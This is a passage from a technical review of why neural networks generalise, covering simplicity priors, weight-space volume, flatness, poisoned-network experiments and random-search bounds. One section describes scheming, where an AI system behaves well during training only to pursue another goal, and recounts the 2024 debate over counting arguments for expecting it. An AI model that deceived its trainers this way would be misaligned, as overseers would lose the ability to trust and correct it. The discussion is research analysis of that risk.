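If the prior explains these results, it should be possible to predict the complexity of trained networks without training any. A function that gives wrong answers on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random training examples with probability of about (1 − ε)^m. Mingard and colleagues grouped functions by complexity and used the approximation

P(K|S) ∝ P(K) × (1 − ε(K))^m.

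Here P(K|S) is the probability of ending at a function of complexity K, averaged over training sets of size m. The first factor, P(K), comes from random networks and does not depend on the data. The second factor is the average of (1 − ε)^m over the five functions closest to the target that a search found at each complexity level. It depends on the data and not on the network.

For eight targets with Lempel-Ziv scores from 31.5 to 143.5, the predictions resembled the training results for both σ_w = 1 and σ_w = 8. It made little difference whether the predictions used the single best function or the best 50. A third calculation, with a very wide network that approximates a Gaussian process, gave similar distributions when the researchers switched to squared-error loss.

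The formula's success is surprising because it treats every function at a level as though it fitted the data as well as the best five. Mingard and colleagues justify the formula by its success and say they would like a proper derivation. Idealised counting suggests one reason it works. There are C(128, e) functions that differ from the target on e inputs, and most of them have a complexity of about K_t + log2 C(128, e), where K_t is the target's complexity. That level contains about 2^(K_t) × C(128, e) functions in total, so functions close to the target make up about the same fraction, 2^(−K_t), of every level above the target's own. This constant fraction cancels when one scales the probabilities to add up to 1. The reasoning fails if the target is so complex that unrelated functions fit the training set more often than functions close to the target do.

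The test covers only the complexity of the trained functions, which is easier to predict than the functions themselves. Two learners could produce equally complex functions and still make different mistakes. But the test does show that a prior measured before training accounts for much of the difference between the two kinds of network, at least on this problem.

### Digits and photographs

Mingard and colleagues ran a similar comparison on images, using fully connected tanh networks with 200 units per layer. They trained on 1,000 images from MNIST or 5,000 from CIFAR-10 until the network fitted every label. Test error rose as they increased σ_w or added layers, both of which move the network further into the chaotic regime.

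To examine the prior, they drew 20,000 sets of random weights and calculated the critical sample ratio for each on 1,000 MNIST images. This ratio is the share of images close to a decision boundary. Raising σ_w from 1 to 2 made high ratios much more likely. They then trained 1,000 networks on MNIST with the correct labels, and again after corrupting 25% and 50% of the training labels, which makes the data more complex. The networks with the stronger bias had a clear advantage with correct labels, but the advantage shrank as the share of corrupted labels grew. This matches the pattern for simple and complex targets in the seven-bit problem.

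The image results are consistent with the account, but they do not test whether the two effects cancel. That test requires comparing how fast individual probabilities fall with how fast the number of labellings grows. The critical sample ratio is a fraction, not a length in bits, and nobody counted how many labellings have each value of it. There were also too many images for the researchers to calculate how well the functions at each level fit the data, so they could not predict the results of training as they had for the toy problem.

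### The referees' objections

*Nature Communications* published the referees' reports on this work and the replies to them in a *Peer Review File*. One referee recommended publication from the start, while a second opposed it in two reports. The second referee objected that real networks do not learn Boolean functions and that nobody uses a ten-layer network with 40 units per layer on seven input bits. This referee suggested a title that limited the claim to that setting, and considered the image experiments too preliminary to support a broader claim.

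Mingard and colleagues replied by comparing the toy problem to the Ising model in physics, which explains how magnetism arises despite leaving out most of the detail of real magnets. Their small network can represent every function in the toy problem, so it could overfit. The referee maintained the objections in a second report. Mingard and colleagues then added an experiment with 128 input bits, which give 2^128 possible inputs. An ordinary network generalised on simple targets but not on complex ones, and networks with a slightly larger σ_w did not generalise at all.

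The replies address the complaint about size better than the complaint about data. Overfitting occurs in the toy problem, and the added experiment shows that the effect of σ_w also appears in a much larger problem. But with 128 input bits, a function is a string of 2^128 answers, which is far too long to measure its complexity in full, so the evidence that P(K) is flat still comes from functions of seven input bits or fewer.

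A third referee, who joined in the second round, asked whether the question was still open. Very wide networks behave like kernel methods, which make predictions from the similarity between inputs, and theorists can already calculate the test error of these methods. They break the kernel into components, each with an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the kernel favours it. If the target is a combination of a few components with large eigenvalues, the error is low. In the seven-bit problem, the components are Yang and Salman's products of input bits.

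Mingard and colleagues answered that this theory gives the error once the target and the kernel are known, but does not explain why the kernels of neural networks suit so many real tasks. They argued that explaining this requires considering all the functions that a network could have learned but did not. They admitted that they had tried and failed to build a comparable explanation for problems with continuous outputs. The referee accepted the answer and recommended publication.

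Kernel theory predicts the error numerically, while the complexity account predicts the rough distribution of complexities and describes the favoured functions without referring to a particular kernel. Neither shows that real tasks have simple solutions. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* treats the claim that a bias towards simplicity is good as a separate final step in the argument, and *Solomonoff induction* (2026) describes such a bias as a restrictive assumption, like those any learning method must make.

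The third referee also asked how σ_w affects the test error of ReLU networks. Changing σ_w alters both the prior and the starting point of training, which complicates the main experiment. ReLU networks separate the two effects because their prior hardly changes with σ_w. With cross-entropy loss, they still generalised well as σ_w increased, which supports the view that the tanh networks failed because of their prior. With squared-error loss, however, the ReLU networks generalised worse as σ_w increased. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) summarises the tanh experiment as showing that the chaotic regime weakens the bias and harms generalisation. Both happen, but the ReLU results with squared-error loss show that larger starting weights can harm generalisation even when the prior stays almost the same.

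## 2024: the dispute over counting functions or counting parameter settings

In 2024, the fact that networks seldom overfit became evidence in a debate about AI risk. Some researchers worry about scheming, in which an AI system behaves well during training only as a means to some other goal. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* examined a "counting argument" for expecting it. According to this argument, an honest system needs fairly specific goals to do well in training, while a schemer could do just as well with almost any long-term goal, so other things being equal, training should produce a schemer.

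Belrose and Pope (2024) answered with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. The parody argues that a network must compute a fairly specific function to generalise, but an overfit network can do almost anything on unseen inputs, so there are "more" overfit networks and SGD should find one. Since networks usually generalise, Belrose and Pope concluded that arguments of this form are unsound.

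### Four-digit addition

Their numbers come from a 2022 experiment in which Caballero and colleagues trained a network to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 10^8 pairs, and the sums run from 0 to 19,998, so there are 19,999 possible answers. A function assigns one answer to each pair, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 functions, or about 10^430,100,828. The training set had 992 problems, and 19,999^99,999,008 functions, or about 10^430,096,561, match its answers.

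A function picked at random from these would get about 5,000 of the 100 million unseen problems right. Belrose and Pope report that the share of functions with more than 50% test accuracy is too small for standard high-precision software to compute, but working with logarithms gives an estimate of one in 10^185,000,000. Networks trained on this task still generalise.

The count includes functions that a modest network could not represent. Writing down one of these functions takes about 179 megabytes, so a network would need about 45 million 32-bit weights to be able to represent most of the functions counted. Belrose and Pope argue that this limit does not explain why networks generalise, because networks can represent overfit functions. They cite poisoned networks, which fit their training data and fail elsewhere.

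The parody also implies that larger networks should generalise worse, because they can express more functions. According to Belrose and Pope, wider networks usually generalise better and never worse, if engineers adjust the starting weights and learning rate to the width. This prediction is a weaker test of the count than the first, because once a network can express every function, as in the seven-bit problem, widening it adds no overfit functions.

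Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possible outcome when there is no known reason to favour any of them. The resulting probabilities depend on how one divides up the outcomes. Counting the faces of a die gives each a probability of 1/6, which is correct because people make dice to land on each face equally often. But if all orientations of a die in space were equally likely, it should often come to rest on a corner. One could also reason that any event either happens or does not, and give it a probability of one half.

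One can apply the principle of indifference either to the functions a network can represent or to its weights. Belrose and Pope discuss, but do not accept, a restricted version from the philosopher Michael Huemer, who would apply it only to variables that explain the others. Under this version, one would count weights, because they determine the function. The meaning of "equally likely" would still be unsettled, because no uniform distribution covers all the real numbers. One therefore has to choose a range for the weights, and with tanh units that choice can determine whether a network overfits.

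### Hubinger's line

In the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that the parody counts the wrong things. His example was a set of data points on a straight line. A learner can fit them with the line, or it can memorise each point and output anything elsewhere. There seems to be one way to learn the line and a vast number of ways to memorise the points, so the learner should memorise.

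Hubinger accepts that the option that can be learned in more ways is more likely, but he denies that there is only one way to learn the line. Many programs compute the same line. Adding comments or other text that has no effect to the shortest one, for example, gives more such programs, and each of them counts as a way to learn the line.

He makes the comparison with strings of bits. Suppose a program for the line takes n bits, and a program that memorises takes 2n bits for its core logic, followed by m bits that set its answers on unseen inputs. If we count functions, there are 2^m that memorise and only one line. But in a string of the same total length, 2n + m, the program for the line leaves n + m bits free. So 2^(n+m) strings compute the line and only 2^m memorise, a ratio of 2^n however large m is.

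Another commenter made the same calculation for a network with one megabyte of memory. If a lookup table of the training data fills half of it, about 2^4,000,000 versions are possible. If a simple algorithm takes one kilobyte, there are about 2^7,992,000. The commenter added that a program needs a way to recognise the training data if it follows the rule there and does something else everywhere else. If a short test can do that, the count gives little reason to expect sensible answers on new inputs. This is the same exception as a training set of exactly the inputs that begin with 0.

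Hubinger's method also accounts for the 430-million-digit number. Some programs just list an answer for each of the 100 million addition problems. If the answers are random, a list gets all 992 training problems right with probability 19,999^-992, which is about 10^-4,267, or 2^-14,173. The other answers on the list can be anything, so they do not affect this figure. A program that adds is therefore more probable than all the fitting lists together if it is shorter than about 14,173 bits, or 1,770 characters. A program for addition is far shorter than that in any ordinary programming language.

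In this calculation every extra bit halves a program's probability, so α, the steepness of the bias, is 1 by construction. For a neural network, α has to be measured, and it can be too low, as it was for the tanh networks with large starting weights. Hubinger's reply shows that the huge number of overfit functions isn't in itself a reason to expect overfitting, but it can't show that a given network's bias is steep enough.

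A commenter asked why larger networks generalise better if simplicity is the explanation. Hubinger suggested that larger networks are more biased towards simplicity. He reasoned that a small network can only run algorithms that need little computation, so its size partly favours fast algorithms. A larger network can run more algorithms, including simple ones that need more computation. He added that if Occam's razor is right, a learner generalises exactly to the extent that it approximates a preference for simplicity, so larger networks must approximate one better because they generalise better.

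The first argument is a conjecture, and the evidence from deeper networks is mixed. Extra layers normally strengthen the bias with ReLU units but can weaken it with tanh units. The second argument assumes the explanation it is meant to support.

### From bits to weights

Belrose replied that none of this describes neural networks, because training adjusts the weights of a circuit with a fixed structure, size and running time, and does not search through programs of different lengths. She also objected to calling the bitstring count "indifference", since it makes short programs exponentially more probable than long ones. Hubinger answered that this preference follows from treating each bit as equally likely to be 0 or 1, although he acknowledged that the result depends on the choice of programming language. He said one could easily restrict the count to algorithms of a fixed size, and that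 he had used bitstrings because they are simple to reason about. He complained that Belrose and Pope had no formalism that predicts generalisation.

Networks have something like free bits. If a ReLU unit receives a negative total on every input, it always outputs zero, and the weights leading out of it can take any value without changing the function. Other kinds of duplication do not favor simple functions. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves the function unchanged, and a layer of 40 units can be ordered in about 8 × 10^47 ways, but this applies equally to overfit networks. A simple function can occupy more of parameter space than an overfit one only through weights that are free to vary for the simple function but must be precise for the overfit one.

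Having a short program does not guarantee that a function occupies much of weight space, as parity shows. Program length is at best a rough guide to a function's share of that space, and on this point the evidence favours Belrose.

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, suggested a reading of Hubinger's argument that doesn't involve programs. On this reading, the number of bits needed to specify a set of networks is the number needed to locate it in the space of starting weights, so a set that takes up 1/1,024 of that space needs ten bits. This makes the count relevant to real networks, but "simple" then only means "probable", an ambiguity that Belrose and Pope had already criticised.

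Hubinger also said that one should count algorithms. Belrose doubted that there is any fact about which algorithm a network implements beyond its weights and the function they compute. This disagreement may matter for questions about a system's goals, but it matters much less for overfitting, because P(f) depends only on the weights and the function, and one can tell whether a function is overfit from its outputs.

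### Turner's memo and Carlsmith's reply

The researcher Alex Turner had read a draft of the essay that blamed the error on counting functions instead of parameter settings. He thought the published version was weaker because it replaced this explanation with a general attack on the principle of indifference. His own memo, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (March 2024), kept the draft's explanation. Turner wrote that a sound argument would have to estimate how much of parameter space computes each kind of function, allowing for the symmetries of the architecture. He mentioned evidence that this volume closely approximates the probability that SGD finds a given function. This evidence is strongest when labels are clean and plentiful.

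A comment under the memo objected that people known for counting arguments, such as Hubinger, do not endorse counting functions. Turner was not persuaded that Hubinger's arguments had been about parameter settings, because Hubinger agreed that nobody understands parameter space well enough to count in it effectively. Turner considered bitstrings even less relevant than functions, which at least have something to do with neural networks.

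Carlsmith's reply, also among the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, defended a looser kind of counting. If we know only that Bob ate out in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one, Carlsmith would put a high probability on a Chinese restaurant. Suppose the town also has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses, and we learn that Bob went golfing last week. Carlsmith doubts that this should change our guess about dinner very much. Similarly, he thinks it would have been reasonable to expect overfitting before anyone had seen how networks behave. That expectation turned out to be wrong, as guesses made from ignorance often are.

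This justifies the guess only for someone with no better information. Carlsmith agrees that evidence about what SGD favours would quickly outweigh any count. He asks what property SGD selects for if it avoids overfit functions, and names simplicity as an obvious candidate.

Belrose and Pope also parodied the simplicity argument. In their parody, an overfit network can do something very simple outside the training set, such as always giving the same answer, so overfitting should be simpler than generalising. Carlsmith objected that fitting the training data and then switching to a completely different function does not seem simple. The addition problem supports his objection. The rule "add" needs no list of problems, but the rule "add if the problem is one of these 992, otherwise answer 0" has to include one, which takes about 17,900 bits if the problems were chosen at random.

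Other commenters argued that the failure of the counting argument for overfitting proves little, because engineers spent years looking for methods that do not overfit. Some pointed to weight penalties, dropout and early stopping. These techniques cannot be the whole explanation, since Zhang and colleagues' networks generalised without explicit regularisation. But engineers may well have settled on certain architectures and starting weights because they did not lead to overfitting. An engineer who tried the tanh networks with large starting weights would have seen them overfit and tried something else.

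### Agreement about functions, disagreement about networks

Nobody in the main exchange thought that a uniform count over functions predicts what networks learn. Hubinger called such a count "never a sound thing to do", and the parody depends on its prediction being false. Belrose accepted that the calculation is correct if each function is weighted by its probability under the distribution engineers use to set a network's starting parameters. She would not call this a counting argument, because it does not rely on indifference, but she allowed that the difference might be one of terminology. When she suggested the Gaussian process of a very wide network as a prior, Hubinger replied, "that's exactly the sort of counting argument that I like!"

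Hubinger and Turner were less hopeful about carrying it out. They agreed that researchers do not understand parameter space well enough, which is fair for large networks. For overfitting in small problems, though, the Oxford group had been estimating P(f) since 2018. Neither side used those estimates to calculate the total probability of overfit functions.

The main remaining disagreement is about why some functions fill more of weight space than others. Hubinger treats a preference for short programs as a reasonable first approximation. Belrose points to work showing that random networks favour low-frequency functions, whose outputs change little when the input changes. The two accounts imply different prior probabilities for parity, and its very low prior probability fits Belrose's.

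## 2017 to 2025: measuring the volume that overfit networks occupy

Comparing how much of weight space good and bad networks fill requires some bad networks, which ordinary training rarely produces. In *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning*, Wu, Zhu and E (2017) made them by training networks on S together with an attack dataset of extra images with wrong labels. A large network can fit both, so it classifies every image in S correctly but does badly on new ones. They varied the size of the attack dataset and its weight in the training loss (the error score that training minimises), and obtained networks that all fitted S almost perfectly but differed widely in test accuracy.

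They conjectured that

Vol(B_bad) / Vol(B_good) ≈ 0,

where B_good and B_bad are the basins of attraction of the good and bad solutions. By itself this comes close to restating the puzzle. If random starts nearly always lead to good solutions, then B_good must contain nearly all the random starts. An explanation has to connect the size of these basins to some property of the solutions.

Wu and colleagues estimated the volume from curvature. Close to a solution, the loss rises roughly like a bowl. Moving a distance x_i along the bowl's ith axis adds h_i x_i²/2, where h_i is the curvature along that axis. The weights that keep the rise below c fill an ellipsoid with radii √(2c/h_i), so its volume is proportional to 1/√(h_1 h_2 … h_n). Most of the curvatures were close to zero, which would make this volume almost infinite, so they multiplied only the largest ones. They did this for networks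 of 3,781 weights trained on 512 images. For a network with about half a million weights, trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, they used a cruder overall measure. In both cases the networks with poor test accuracy were in more sharply curved bowls. But they could not use the measure to rank networks of similar accuracy, and they conceded that curvature gives only a rough estimate of volume.

### Poisoned networks

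Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, measured volume more directly. They made their bad networks by minimising a "poisoned" loss,

(1 − β) × [average of −log p over S] + β × [average of −log(1 − p) over the poison set],

where p is the probability the network gives to the true label and β is the share of poison examples in each training batch. The first term is small when the network is right on S. The second is small when it is wrong on the poison set, which comes from the same source as S.

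They trained ResNet-18 both ways on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, with the same settings apart from β. Both networks labelled every training image correctly, but the ordinary one scored 97.1% on the test set and the poisoned one 28.2%. This is the most direct evidence for premise 1, that networks can express overfit functions, because it uses a standard architecture and the true training labels.

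Bad solutions are also easy to find near the path that SGD takes. On the swiss roll, a toy problem in which two classes of points spiral around each other, Huang and colleagues started poisoned training from points along SGD's path and found a bad solution close to every one. These solutions had a test accuracy below 53%, compared with 50% for guessing and 98.5% for the solution SGD itself reached.

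Pictures of the swiss roll show why the bad solutions might be fragile. A poisoned network has to give wrong answers all around its training points, so its decision boundaries pass very close to them, and many points lie in small, isolated regions of their own class. A slight change in the weights shifts the boundaries, and the network then misclassifies some of these points. An ordinary network's boundaries are well away from the training points, so its weights can change more before it misclassifies any.

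Huang and colleagues measured this volume by moving away from each trained network in 3,000 random directions and recording how far they could go before the training loss reached 0.1. On SVHN, they estimated that the regions around good networks were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger in volume than those around bad ones. A modest difference in width can produce this gap, because volume grows as the width to the power n, where n is the number of weights. The network they trained on CIFAR-10 had 270,000 weights, and at that size a region that is 9% wider in every direction has 10^10,000 times the volume.

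In their last experiment, Huang and colleagues made the simple rule occupy little volume. They arranged two classes of points in rings that a circle could separate, then narrowed the gap until any such circle had to pass very close to points on both sides. The networks stopped learning the circle and instead learned an irregular boundary that picked out some points of one class and stayed clear of the more numerous points of the other. A circle is just as simple a rule when the gap is narrow, so volume, not simplicity, predicted the outcome here, although the paper shows only two such networks.

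### Estimating a volume from random directions

Scherlis and Belrose (2025) developed this method further in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. They start from a trained network, the anchor, and estimate how much of the weight space around it gives networks that behave in nearly the same way. They measure the difference in behaviour by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two networks give to the possible answers, averaged over a set of inputs, without using the labels. The divergence is zero if the networks agree exactly. Their usual cutoff is 0.01 nats, which is about the divergence between a network that gives a yes-or-no question even odds and one that gives it 57 to 43.

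From the anchor they pick a random direction u and search along it for the distance r(u) at which the divergence reaches the cutoff. They repeat this for perhaps 1,000 directions. The volume of the region is then

V_n × average of r(u)^n,

where V_n is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. With two weights, this is π times the average squared radius, the ordinary formula for an area. The region contains only the points that a straight line from the anchor can reach without crossing the cutoff.

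The region is infinitely long in the direction of any weight that has no effect, such as one attached to a pixel that is blank in every image. Scherlis and Belrose therefore measure the region's volume as the probability that a random draw from the distribution engineers use for starting weights lands in it.

Sampling random directions tends to underestimate the volume of an elongated region. Suppose n is 1,000 and the region is an ellipsoid with 500 axes of radius 1 and 500 of radius 100. Its volume, in units of V_n, is 100^500, or 10^1,000. But a random direction has a component along every axis, and the short axes limit how far the ray extends, so nearly every ray has a length of about 1.4. Averaging r^n over these rays gives about 10^150, which is too small by 850 orders of magnitude. The formula is still correct on average, because extremely rare rays along the long axes raise the average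 to the true value. No feasible sample will contain one of these rays, so taking more samples barely helps.

Large overestimates, by contrast, are very unlikely, because an estimate that can't be negative and is correct on average has at most a 1 in 10^m chance of being 10^m times too large. When two versions of the method disagree by thousands of orders of magnitude, the larger answer is almost certainly closer to the truth, so Scherlis and Belrose could compare versions without knowing the true volume.

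Their improvement, preconditioning, is to sample flat directions more often and correct the average for this bias. In the example, stretching the random directions by a factor of 100 along the long axes would turn the ellipsoid into a ball in the new coordinates, so every ray would give the exact volume. Nobody knows the axes for a real network, but the Adam optimiser already keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient, which can serve as a guide to curvature with little extra computation. Using these averages raised the estimates considerably on a network of 4,810 weights. Surprisingly, using the full matrix of curvatures, which should locate the axes best, hardly improved on plain sampling.

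### A language model and a poisoned image classifier

For Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights, Scherlis and Belrose estimated a probability of about

1 in 10^(3.6 × 10^8),

or one in 1 followed by 360 million zeros. That is about twelve decimal digits per weight, more precision than computers normally store. Either the estimate is still far too low, or training has moved many weights to values that the starting distribution makes very unlikely.

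The argument depends on how probable a function is relative to the others that fit the training set, so a tiny probability like this does not count against it. Fixing each of 31 million weights to a single decimal digit would by itself lower the probability by 31 million orders of magnitude, whether or not the network generalised. A good network with a probability of 10^-360,000,000 is still favoured by a factor of 10^10,000 if all the bad ones together have a probability of 10^-360,010,000. The argument would fail only if the bad networks had the larger total probability.

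The comparison that bears on overfitting used ConvNeXt Atto, a convolutional network with 3.4 million weights, on CIFAR-10. By the end of training, the poisoned network had a smaller volume than the normal one, with or without preconditioning. The difference also appeared when the researchers measured behaviour only on clean training images, on which both networks perform well. For much of training, however, the poisoned network had the larger volume. Its volume fell below the normal network's only after about 30,000 steps, around when its performance on ordinary test images and on poison images diverged sharply.

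Scherlis and Belrose explain the delay by noting that volume falls as a network learns, which they also saw in Pythia. Poisoning slowed learning at first, so the poisoned network kept more volume. This explanation is plausible, but it means that volume depends on how much a network has learned as well as how badly it overfits. Comparing the volumes of two networks is therefore informative about overfitting only when both have fitted the training set equally well.

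They also separate volume from the rest of what training does. For two sets of networks A and B that both fit the data,

P(training ends in A) / P(training ends in B) = (volume of A / volume of B) × (density ratio),

where the density ratio records how much more strongly training concentrates on a typical point of A than on a typical point of B. If training sampled exactly from the posterior, networks with equal loss would have a density ratio of 1. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks and defend a weaker claim, that the volume ratio matters more than the density ratio. Their experiment estimates part of the first factor and leaves the second unmeasured.

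### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models whose parameters can change without changing their output, offers a related measure. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, consider the volume V(c) of the weights near a solution whose loss is less than c above the minimum. As c shrinks towards zero,

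V(c) ~ c^λ,

apart from a possible logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. Their definition uses the expected loss on new data, and in practice they estimate λ from the training loss.

If a network has two weights and its loss is w1² + w2², the region where the loss is below c is a disc with an area of πc, so λ, the exponent of c, is 1. If the loss is w1² w2⁴, the region is a thin cross along the two axes, and its area within a fixed distance of the centre shrinks only as c^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. Reducing c by a factor of 16 reduces the first area by a factor of 16 and the second by a factor of about two. For a quadratic bowl like the first loss but with n weights, λ is n/2. A lower λ means that more combinations of weights can change with little effect on the loss, and Lau and colleagues call such a network simpler.

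A network with a low coefficient can still be an unlikely result of a random draw, because the coefficient describes how fast the volume shrinks as c decreases, not how large it is. Suppose one solution has V(c) = c and another has V(c) = 10^-6 × c^(1/4). The second has the lower coefficient, but at c = 0.01 its volume is about 30,000 times smaller. Its volume is larger only when c is below 10^-8.

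To estimate λ, Lau and colleagues take noisy gradient steps around the trained weights, with a pull toward those weights that keeps the samples close. They multiply the average rise in loss by m/ln m, where m is the number of training examples. When they trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum, λ fell and test accuracy rose, even though most runs had a training loss near zero. These results compare normally trained networks with each other, so they give little evidence about why training avoids the far worse overfit ones.

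A clear advantage of the coefficient is that it does not depend on the choice of coordinates, as *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) also points out. A smooth change of variables multiplies the volume near a solution by a roughly constant factor, so it changes the volume but not the exponent. The change in volume is the basis of an older objection to all measurements of this kind.

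### The same function at different scales

If you multiply all the weights leading into a hidden layer of a ReLU network by 10 and divide all those leading out of it by 10, the network still computes exactly the same function. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used this in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* to show that the curvature of the loss at a minimum can be made arbitrarily large without changing any prediction. A network that generalises well therefore has equivalents at extremely sharp minima.

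They also proved that, for a network with one hidden layer, the low-loss region around every solution has infinite volume unless one of the layers is all zeros. If both layers have the same number of weights, rescaling a small box of low-loss weights around the solution by a large enough factor gives a new box that has the same volume and contains the same functions but doesn't overlap the first. Repeating this gives infinitely many separate boxes, all within one connected region. If the layers differ in size, rescaling in one direction makes the boxes grow.

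Under a uniform measure over all weights, good and bad solutions both have infinite volume, so the ratio of their volumes is undefined. Wu and colleagues had replied that training starts near zero and stays fairly close to it, so copies of a solution far from zero hardly matter. Huang and colleagues scaled their steps to the size of the weights, but left open how volume should be defined.

P(f) avoids the problem because it already adds up all the rescaled copies of f, and the total probability under the starting distribution is 1. Dinh and colleagues' broader point, that a change of coordinates can make any region look larger or smaller, doesn't affect P(f) either, because relabeling the points in a region doesn't change its probability. But even under the starting distribution, the volume around a single anchor can shrink when the network is rescaled by a large factor. The network's function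 stays the same, but its new weights are very unlikely to be drawn at random.

Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021), in *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization*, compared the two kinds of measure. On two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, they used attack sets of different sizes to produce networks that fitted S but had a range of test errors. For each network, they measured the curvature at the trained weights and estimated P(f) with a Gaussian process. P(f) fell steadily as test error rose. Curvature was much more loosely related to test error, and that relationship broke down when they used Adam. When they rescaled a trained network by a factor of 5.9, its curvature jumped but P(f) at first stayed the same. Curvature also fell during extra training that left every answer unchanged.

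This is better evidence for the argument than the size of a single region, but it depends on how accurately the Gaussian process approximates the networks. The approximation assumes infinitely wide layers, and one of the networks in the study had hidden layers of only 40 units.

### Extra data and smaller regions

A poisoned network generalises worse than a normal one and has had to fit more examples. Fitting more examples could by itself shrink the network's region. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) separated the two differences by also adding examples with correct labels.

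They first confirmed the earlier finding on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Adding poisoned examples equal to about 3% of the training set made the region noticeably smaller. They then measured the regions of networks trained on large, correctly labelled datasets, using the loss on only a small part of the data. These networks also had smaller regions than networks trained on the small part alone, although they generalised far better. A network trained on 60 MNIST digits scored 67.5% on the test set and one trained on all 60,000 scored 97.7%, but the first had the larger region when measured by the loss on those 60 digits.

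So a small region is not in itself a sign of overfitting. The evidence from poisoned networks shows only a difference in degree, since poisoned examples shrank the region more than the same number of correct ones did.

The result is consistent with the claim that training favours large volumes. With 60 digits, training found the network with the larger region and missed the one that generalised better, so larger volume did not mean better generalisation here. Fan and colleagues describe the networks trained on little data as overfitting, but they did not measure the complexity of the functions. A function can also fail on new data because it is simpler than the target, as often happened on the seven-bit problem when the simplicity bias was strong.

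The preference for large regions was less clear in two other problems. With large enough samples from the swiss roll and from arithmetic modulo 97, training sometimes found networks in smaller regions than networks trained on still more data. In the arithmetic problem, continuing from 500 to 5,000 passes through the data greatly raised test accuracy while the region steadily shrank. Fan and colleagues point out that the differences were no larger than those between random seeds, and they suggest that many small regions could have a large total volume. This suggestion would reconcile the results with the volume hypothesis, but it also means that measurements of single regions cannot refute the hypothesis.

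### From one region to the total

The same difficulty affects the evidence in favour. Huang and colleagues concluded from their gap of 10,000 orders of magnitude that training would almost never find a bad solution. But with ten classes, 10,000 unseen images have 10^10,000 possible labellings, nearly all of them bad. If each labelling had its own region as large as the one around a poisoned network, the combined volume of these regions would make up for the gap. Good solutions could occupy a larger share of the volume than this implies, because the measured gap is a minimum and one region can contain networks that label unseen images in many different ways. The experiments do not determine that share, since they measure the size of regions and not how many there are. This is the same issue as in premise 4, applied to regions instead of functions.

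Poisoned networks may also be unusual among overfit ones, because they have to misclassify thousands of specific images. Networks that do no better than chance on new data don't have to meet that requirement and might occupy more volume.

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* defines the hypothesis by the total volume of the networks that generalise well, among all those that fit the data, and notes that Scherlis and Belrose, and Fan and colleagues, measured regions of low training error instead. Estimating the total requires other methods, such as drawing networks at random until some fit or estimating how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy. The paper calls volume "either tautological or ill-defined" as a basic explanation, because whether a network generalises depends on the target as well as the training set. It treats the large volume of networks that generalise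 well as a consequence of simplicity bias, which can be defined before choosing a target.

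## 2022 to 2026: drawing networks at random until they fit

Measuring the region around one trained network doesn't show how many such regions there are. Random search, also called Guess and Check, avoids this problem. It draws weights at random until it finds a network that makes no mistakes on S. That network is a sample from P_B(f|S), so the chance that it belongs to a given set of networks that fit S is proportional to the set's total volume, however many regions the set contains. Because the procedure uses no gradients, if the networks it finds do better than chance on T, the prior and the data must be responsible. Any further gain from SGD comes from training.

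### How many draws it takes

Each draw fits S with probability P(S). Let E be the expected number of draws. The first draw always costs one, and with probability 1 − P(S) the search is back where it started, so

E = 1 + (1 − P(S)) × E, which gives E = 1/P(S).

With two classes and no bias, P(S) is 2^-m for m examples. Fitting 16 examples then takes about 65,000 draws, and fitting 32 takes 4.3 billion. A simplicity bias reduces the number when the labels follow a simple rule, but far too little to make this practical for an ordinary training set. The PAC-Bayes bound for 10,000 MNIST digits corresponded to a P(S) of about 10^-619, which would require about 10^619 draws. Direct experiments on images have therefore used a few dozen examples at most.

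Berchenko (2024), in *Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning*, and Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, also use the number of draws to give a reason to expect that the chosen network will do well on new data. The target function f* always fits S, so the search stops no later than the first draw that computes f*, which takes 1/P(f*) draws on average. In effect, the search chooses from a list of about 1/P(f*) functions. The draws do not depend on the training data, so the list is fixed in advance and the classical guarantee for a fixed list of functions applies.

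Buzaglo and colleagues prove an exact version for labels without noise. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training set and the search, the error is below

(ln(1/P(f*)) + 3 ln(2/δ)) / m.

The second term is larger than in the classical formula because the length of the list is itself random. With 64 examples and δ = 5%, the upper bound on the error is 39% for a target with a prior probability of one in a million. For a target with the average probability of the seven-bit functions, 3 × 10^-39, the bound is 156%, which guarantees nothing.

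They also derive a statement about volume. For nearly all training sets, the share of fitting networks with an error of ε or more is below

2 × exp(−(εm − ln(1/P(f*))) / 6).

Suppose ln(1/P(f*)) is 1,000 and ε is 10%. With 10,000 examples, the formula gives 2, which sets no limit because a fraction can't exceed 1. With 11,000 examples, at most about one fitting network in eight million has an error of 10% or more. The limit applies to the total volume of these bad networks.

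### A lower limit on the target's share

These guarantees are useful only if P(f*) is reasonably large, and the compression argument gives only an upper limit on it. Berchenko and Buzaglo's group obtain lower limits by replacing program length with more specific measures of complexity.

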